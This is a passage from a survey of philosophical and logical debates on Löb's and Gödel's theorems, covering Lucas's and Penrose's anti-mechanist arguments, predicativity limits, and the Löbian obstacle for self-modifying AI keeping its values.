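C. H. Whiteley showed in 1962 that one can create a similar difficulty for a person without mentioning machines:

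"Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula."

Lucas would contradict himself by asserting the sentence, so he cannot consistently assert it. That makes the sentence true, and everyone else can say so. It would be odd to conclude from this that everyone else has a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

Other critics objected to treating a person as a source of theorems. Daniel Dennett pointed out that people joke, make slips of the tongue and talk nonsense. David Boyer noted that anyone's lifetime output is finite, so a machine could be programmed to reproduce it. Lucas answered that his argument concerns what a person could do, not just what the person actually does in a lifetime. The Löbian question needs a similar idealization. Someone who will never read a proof of more than a billion symbols is like an A0 with a limit on proof length, and T can prove that this person's proofs are reliable,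 though perhaps only by a proof too long for that person to read.

### Not knowing which machine one is

Paul Benacerraf accepted in 1967 that Gödel's theorem has consequences for minds, but thought they were weaker than Lucas had claimed. To construct a theory's Gödel sentence, one has to know the theory in detail, and we might be machines whose program is too complicated for us ever to understand that well. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him. They might help him read the program, but he would still have to establish that a program of that complexity is consistent.

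Gödel had drawn a similarly cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable, meaning no human proof will ever settle them. To see why, suppose that one program lists everything in arithmetic that people could ever prove, and that all of it is true. Then the program never lists 0 = 1. This fact is a true Π1 sentence, which logicians can rewrite as the claim that a certain equation has no whole-number solution. By Gödel's second theorem, this claim is not on the list, so nobody could ever prove it.

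Lucas later claimed that Gödel thought the second alternative false, which would make him an early supporter of the argument against machines. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer either alternative.

Logicians have since studied the question in formal systems with an operator for what an ideal mathematician can know. Suppose she knows that a particular program lists exactly the sentences of arithmetic she can know. She also knows that everything she knows is true, so she knows that the program never lists 0 = 1. This fact can itself be stated as a sentence of arithmetic, so the program must list that sentence, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. William Reinhardt concluded in the 1980s that she cannot know which program describes her. He conjectured that she could still consistently know that *some* program does, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000. Peter Koellner later showed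 that a system of this kind proves Gödel's disjunction but settles neither half of it.

These results support Benacerraf. A machine can know a great deal about itself, including that it is a machine, but it cannot both identify its own program and know that everything the program lists is true. Krajewski (2020) gives general refutations of the arguments that people are not machines, but also accepts as a real consequence of Gödel's theorems that we cannot prove our own consistency.

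### Penrose's appeal to soundness

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), using Turing's theorem about programs that never stop. This version was close to Lucas's and met the same objections. He defended it again in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), but Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found a second argument there that he thought more interesting and more novel. It runs as follows, with a mathematician as the speaker:

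1. Suppose that a formal theory F captures my reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F.
3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ does not prove that sentence.
5. But F′ captures everything I conclude while assuming that I am F, so F′ does prove it.
6. This is a contradiction, so no formal theory captures my reasoning.

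Penrose no longer needs to examine F to establish its consistency, because he relies instead on the mathematician's knowledge of their own soundness. In Löb's terms, the mathematician believes "if I conclude φ, then φ" for every φ. Once "I am F" is added, this belief means that F′ proves its own soundness schema, so by Löb's theorem F′ is inconsistent.

The contradiction shows that the mathematician cannot both be F and know that her reasoning is sound. Penrose accepted that she knows this and concluded that she is not a machine. Chalmers thought the claim to know one's own soundness was the weakest step, and tried to show that it leads to a contradiction by itself. Montague's result about knowledge supports him, because it does not assume that the agent is a machine. A mind that relied on unknown physics would run into the same contradiction if it knew every theorem of its logic, including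 that whatever it knows is true.

Daryl McCullough objected that Penrose's argument requires mathematicians to be sound and to be certain that they are. McCullough was untroubled by the possibility that his own reasoning might be unsound. Drew McDermott pointed out that working mathematicians make mistakes. For example, Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody found the error until Percy Heawood did in 1890. Penrose answered that such mistakes are correctable and that his argument concerns only what mathematicians hold to be "unassailably" true. McDermott found the term too vague. If it excludes whatever later turns out to be wrong, nobody can tell at the time which beliefs qualify.

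Penrose also argued that consciousness depends on quantum processes in the brain that no computer can simulate. He drew a conclusion about technology too, which now looks much worse than the logic. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) writes that AI systems outperform most people at most intellectual tasks defined well enough to judge. Nobody had to design self-reference into these systems. They can discuss Gödel's theorem better than most people can, and they learned to do so from the same training that taught them to discuss plate tectonics. Aaronson thinks Penrose's claim about Gödel and computers is wrong, and says most experts agree, but he leaves open whether consciousness might depend on exotic physics.

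Lucas could accept all of this, because he allowed in 1961 that machines might reproduce any *particular* piece of mental behaviour and denied only that one machine could reproduce all of it. But then his argument gives no reason to expect people and machines to differ in practice, since the sentence that a given machine can never produce may be one that no person can recognise as true either.

### From accepting a theory to accepting its soundness

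Suppose that, given unlimited time, a mathematician would accept exactly T's theorems as true sentences of arithmetic. If she accepted every instance of the soundness schema for T, those instances would be theorems of T, and by Löb's theorem she would accept every sentence. So if she is consistent, there is at least one instance she never accepts.

This seems strange, because she accepts every axiom and rule of T. If someone handed her a description of T, she would presumably find nothing wrong with it and conclude that it was sound.

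Many logicians and philosophers think that anyone who accepts a theory is thereby committed to its soundness, even though the theory does not prove it. *Reflective Bayesianism* gives the everyday version of this argument, which is that people would not use an axiomatic system they seriously doubted. People also regularly defend their systems with arguments that the systems cannot express. For example, a philosopher who holds that set theory is the foundation of all rational thought has to go beyond set theory to argue that it is consistent. The logician Solomon Feferman tried to describe exactly what people ought to accept once they have accepted a given theory.

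Walter Dean objected in 2015 that accepting a theory does not always commit a person to its soundness. His example was finitists, who accept calculations with particular numbers but no reasoning about infinite totalities. William Tait had argued in 1981 that finitist reasoning goes exactly as far as a theory called primitive recursive arithmetic. If so, a finitist can accept each proof in this theory individually, but showing that all of them are correct requires methods the finitist rejects.

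The theory U raises another difficulty for the commitment view. U is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, so adding the soundness schema for U produces a contradiction. Defenders of the view can rightly reply that nobody should accept U, but the example shows that moving from accepting a theory to accepting its soundness is not always safe. The move is safe if the theory is sound, but that is what the person was trying to establish.

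Even if the commitment is real, people can take it on in steps. The mathematician could accept T on Monday, judge T sound and accept T+1 on Tuesday, accept T+2 on Wednesday, and so on. A program could do the same by adding one soundness schema a day. After the first step, neither would be limited to the theorems of T. If they continued forever, they would eventually accept each theorem of T+ω, but they would never accept that T+ω is sound.

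This is probably how people move from accepting PA to accepting that PA is sound. But the theory they come to trust is an earlier one. A1 needs to trust a successor whose theory is at least as strong as its own, and on Monday the mathematician has no proof that what she accepts on Tuesday will be true. People's confidence in PA therefore doesn't show that they can do what A1 cannot.

### Can anyone say where acceptance must stop?

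In 2005, eight years before he wrote about the machine M, Weaver raised a general objection to attempts to draw such limits. Suppose we can show that a rational person would accept every sentence in some set S. Weaver argued in *Predicativity beyond Γ0* that the person should be able to see this too, and could then go beyond S, for instance by accepting that S is consistent. So S does not include everything the person would accept.

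He was criticizing a well-known analysis of predicativism, the view that one must not define a set by reference to a totality that already includes it. Feferman and Kurt Schütte had independently concluded that predicativists can establish every ordinal below Γ₀, an ordinal much larger than ε₀, but not Γ₀ itself. In one version of the analysis, predicativists move up through a hierarchy of theories. Once they have proved that a notation *a* stands for an ordinal, they may accept whatever the theory at level *a* proves.

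Weaver asked why they should not then accept the general principle:

for every *a*, if *a* stands for an ordinal, whatever the theory at level *a* proves is true.

With this principle, predicativists could reach Γ₀. The analysis requires them to apply it correctly in each case but never to recognise it as a general principle. Georg Kreisel had defended this on the grounds that the general statement involves the concept of predicative proof, which has no place in predicative mathematics. Weaver replied that each single application involves the concept just as much. He added that, by the same reasoning, predicativists could make particular inferences by modus ponens but not accept modus ponens in general.

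He also pointed out that one reaches Γ₀ through an infinite sequence of smaller ordinals, and that the step from each to the next is essentially the same. People who understand ordinary induction should be able to conclude that they can reach every ordinal in the sequence, and therefore Γ₀ too.

In *Nik Weaver's conceptualism and the correctness of the Schütte-Feferman analysis*, a contributor to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics objected that it is unclear what it means for even an imaginary person to accept infinitely many statements. Feferman wrote a detailed critique, and Weaver (2005) announced a full reply in *Solomon Feferman's response to "Predicativity beyond Gamma_0"*. *Poincaré–Weyl's Predicativity* (Avron, 2024) also rejects Γ₀ as the limit and defines much larger ordinals in a predicative set theory.

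Weaver's complaint is persuasive about Γ₀, because the general principle seems no more doubtful than its applications, but it does not show that every such limit is mistaken. We may need assumptions that a person lacks to show that they would accept all of S. Weaver allowed for several exceptions, including a person who sees that each statement in S has an acceptable proof but still cannot accept them all. He found it hard to imagine a plausible set of beliefs with this effect. Yet his own machine M is in this position when it proves that every instance of a claim is provable but cannot prove the general claim. By Löb's theorem, the same is true of any consistent reasoner whose conclusions match a theory like T. The complaint does show that such reasoners cannot recognise the limit as their own, because anyone who could say "I accept exactly the theorems of T, and they are all true" would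 already have gone beyond T.

### Giving a machine whatever people have

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff held in 2013 that any such limit applies to people as much as to machines, and that if people have a way round it, designers could give it to a machine. The first claim is plausible because Löb's proof depends only on how provability or belief behaves, not on what the reasoner is made of. The second assumes that Lucas and Penrose are wrong and that someone can find out how people get round the limit. If, as Benacerraf suspected, our program is too complicated for us to understand, the only way to give a machine our method may be to copy a whole brain.

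A comment on a review of MIRI's research by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy similarly argued that the AI systems MIRI had in mind did not have to resemble theorem provers any more than people do. Critics drew the opposite lesson from the comparison. In a 2013 forum discussion, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, pointed out that people predict their own future behaviour reasonably well without running into Löb's theorem, and he saw no argument that AI would be different. Christiano answered that nobody yet had a formal account of reasoning such as "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". If people reason this way successfully, he thought, there is something interesting left to understand.

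Fallenstein agreed with Steinhardt that ordinary human reasoning does not run into the obstacle, but doubted that it is reliable enough. Fallenstein imagined a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain that tries to become superintelligent without losing its values, by making billions of mostly small changes to itself. It judges each change by careful but ordinary reasoning. Fallenstein expected that the emulation would stop working or end up with very different values, unless it realised how much confidence each change required and gave up on most of them.

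This pessimism comes from how small risks accumulate over many rewrites. In an interview by Muehlhauser (2013), *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein estimated that a risk below one in 100 billion per change would be low enough for a 99% chance of success, but did not think that careful judgement alone could reach that standard.

Steinhardt had suggested a way to relax this requirement, using random processes whose failures tend to coincide. For example, if each of a billion changes has a 1% chance of failing, but all the failures fall in the same 1% of cases, the total risk is only 1%. Fallenstein accepted that this allows somewhat larger risks at some steps, but thought that most steps would still need extremely high confidence. Experiments could not provide that confidence, because nobody can simulate in advance what a much more powerful mind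 will do.

Muehlhauser argued that people's goals change quite often and that the changes they make to themselves are small, even though people may feel that they change themselves all the time without losing their goals. When he gave up fundamentalist Christianity for scientific naturalism, he began to weigh evidence very differently, but as far as anyone knows, his brain kept using the same basic learning algorithms. Fallenstein added that people's values vary only within a narrow range. Some people become environmentalists, but nobody comes to believe that all everyday tools must be triangular, though a redesigned brain might produce values that strange.

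Steinhardt did not think the emulation captured the main disagreement. He mainly objected that the case for studying Löb's theorem was very abstract and lacked concrete examples. He confirmed, with some hedging, that he expected some form of reasoning, closer to human reasoning than to logic, to escape Löb's theorem and still be safe enough for a self-modifying AI. Fallenstein, who like Steinhardt had no evidence from a mind that had rewritten itself, thought this possible but not very likely, and asked how anyone would find such a form of reasoning.

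Fallenstein could imagine a person succeeding, but only by proving theorems about each change and having a computer check the proofs. Suppose the emulation accepts a change only after checking a proof in T that the change preserves its values. It can trust T on the same informal grounds as people trust PA. All the proofs share the risk that it is wrong about T, so that risk doesn't grow with the number of changes. But Löb's theorem becomes relevant again if a change affects how the emulation will judge later changes and the new version also relies on proofs in T. The emulation is then in the same position as A1. Like A1's designers, it has to fill the gap with its informal trust in T, and it has no proof that its own judgement deserves that trust.
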